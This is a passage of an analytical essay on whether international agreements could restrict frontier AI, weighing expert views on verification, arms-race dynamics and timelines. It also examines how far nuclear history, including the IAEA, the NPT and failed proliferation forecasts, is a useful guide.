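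Others would govern the direction of research or the use of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race to loosen rules on AI products, because each country bears most of the harm from its own accidents. They compare this with nuclear power, which had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race. Their argument excludes military AI, so someone could accept it and still expect a race for military advantage.

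Verdicts differ partly because people disagree about how large the danger is. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects states that fear AI more to worry less about sovereignty. Many governments accepted nuclear inspections because they considered the risk of nuclear war unacceptable. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more.

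Fear also means that inspections don't have to be as good. Suppose a government would gain 50 by cheating undetected. If it expected to lose only 2 from a renewed race, inspectors would need a 96% chance of catching it in time to deter it. If it expected to lose 20, they would need a 71% chance. A government that feared its own secret project would also expect to gain less from cheating, which would lower the figure further.

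Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record. They compare it to the asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth, when further observation could show that the true risk was zero. Until research settles the matter, they prefer policies that would help whichever side is right. Someone who thinks the danger could arrive before the research is done would not want to wait for it.

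Verdicts differ partly because writers define success differently. If a restriction delayed the spread of a dangerous capability by six months, Toner could count it as a success, provided defenders used the time well. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which software makers can repair flaws and health services can prepare for an outbreak. Barnett would probably call the same outcome a failure, because someone had already trained the dangerous model and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

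Whether a limit counts as a success also depends on when it should end. None of the treaties Finke surveys, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, specifies what would make it unnecessary. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Under this plan, a halt that ended after ten years because engineers had learned to build safe systems would be a success, but someone who wanted a permanent ban would consider it a failure.

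Verdicts depend partly on how much time there is before dangerous AI arrives. The IAEA began work twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and built-in chip monitoring might take up to eight years. Both timetables are tolerable if dangerous AI is fifteen years away, but if it is two years away, governments would have to rely on blunt measures such as switching off data centres.

A short timetable also weakens resilience. Toner says she would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Slow adoption by businesses would not necessarily help, because attackers can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

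Verdicts depend partly on whether one bad condition is enough to prevent an agreement. Suppose each of the six conditions has an independent 70% chance of being good enough when governments negotiate. An agreement that needs all six has a 12% chance, while one that needs at least four has a 74% chance. In practice the conditions would probably improve together, which would raise the 12% figure, since a frightening accident could win over scientists, companies and generals at the same time.

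Analysts disagree about whether some past treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, succeeded, so past treaties do not settle which rule is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* comes close to treating verification as decisive. It asks whether states could check compliance with an agreement and, if so, whether they would accept the monitoring.

### Whether the nuclear past misleads

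People in all three groups reason from nuclear history, including those who use it to argue against restriction. Klyman and Piliero think the comparison with AI obscures more than it clarifies. They argue that a country can run nuclear power stations on imported fuel without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. No comparable sign distinguishes a model that helps chemists find medicines from one that helps a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

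They would limit behaviour instead. One of their precedents is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. That example is discouraging, because American officials accused China of breaking the pledge within a few years.

Röhrlich replies that the line between civilian and military nuclear technology was never as clear as critics suppose, and that most proliferation crises were arguments about where it lay. France, for example, extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel. Governments negotiated the line and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the strongest available. This weakens Klyman and Piliero's objection but does not remove it, because nuclear inspectors can at least measure uranium enrichment.

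Chesterman raises a different objection in Just Security. He argues that governments negotiated the IAEA's founding while people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that there is no comparable evidence of AI's destructive power. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan soon after the bombings supports her view.

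Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that differences can be instructive too. In a work she reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, counting on secrecy to hold rivals back. This lesson does not depend on AI resembling a bomb, because if wartime military security could not protect the project's secrets, a private company probably could not protect its own.

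Another work in the review combines the theory of arms races with that of patent races, and finds that safety research can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Only part of that model comes from nuclear history. Hatz also reports that the method is limited, partly because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different policies. Researchers can therefore use nuclear history to identify possible dangers and options for AI, but not to calculate the odds that a treaty would succeed.

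### How confident forecasts turned out

President Kennedy's 1963 forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s proved too pessimistic. By the end of that decade, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. Many more countries could have built one, as Vermeer notes, so the mistake was to assume that those able to build it would do so. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, and warnings like his may have helped bring about the controls that kept them from coming true. Röhrlich finds that several people involved in the early nuclear age also thought they could not prevent the weapons from spreading.

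Forecasts of successful control have failed too. Vermeer writes that some American policymakers expected to keep their nuclear monopoly indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because the West controlled the richest known uranium ore. But Soviet engineers found other ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe, spies supplied an American design, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. Two of the project's scientific leaders, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

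In 1994 President Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze and then dismantle its nuclear programme under a new agreement. The freeze on its plutonium plants lasted about eight years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Groves mistakenly trusted a chokepoint in the supply of one input, which should worry anyone who expects control of chips to keep China behind for long. Kennedy's mistake is a similar warning for anyone who infers from falling costs that dangerous AI must spread everywhere. Both forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong, so they cannot show how often such predictions fail.

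### Forecasting an AI agreement

The chance of an AI agreement depends heavily on what counts as one. A forecaster who accepted any formal arrangement between the United States and China could have counted the incident channel announced in September 2026. Dasdan's test, a verified year-long pause, is much harder to meet. A forecast for "an AI treaty" is ambiguous unless it defines which kind of agreement would count.

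Barnett's own forecast is that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today. Finke cites surveys suggesting that the public in the United States and Britain might support limits on AI, but notes that data are sparse for most countries. Voter support is also weak evidence that governments will agree.

Opinion could change quickly after a disaster, and Chesterman suggests in Just Security that effective regulation may have to wait for one. The talks on autonomous weapons are a test with a deadline, since governments have promised to develop an instrument by 2028. Success would be weak evidence that frontier AI can be governed unless the instrument is binding and the United States, Russia and China accept it.
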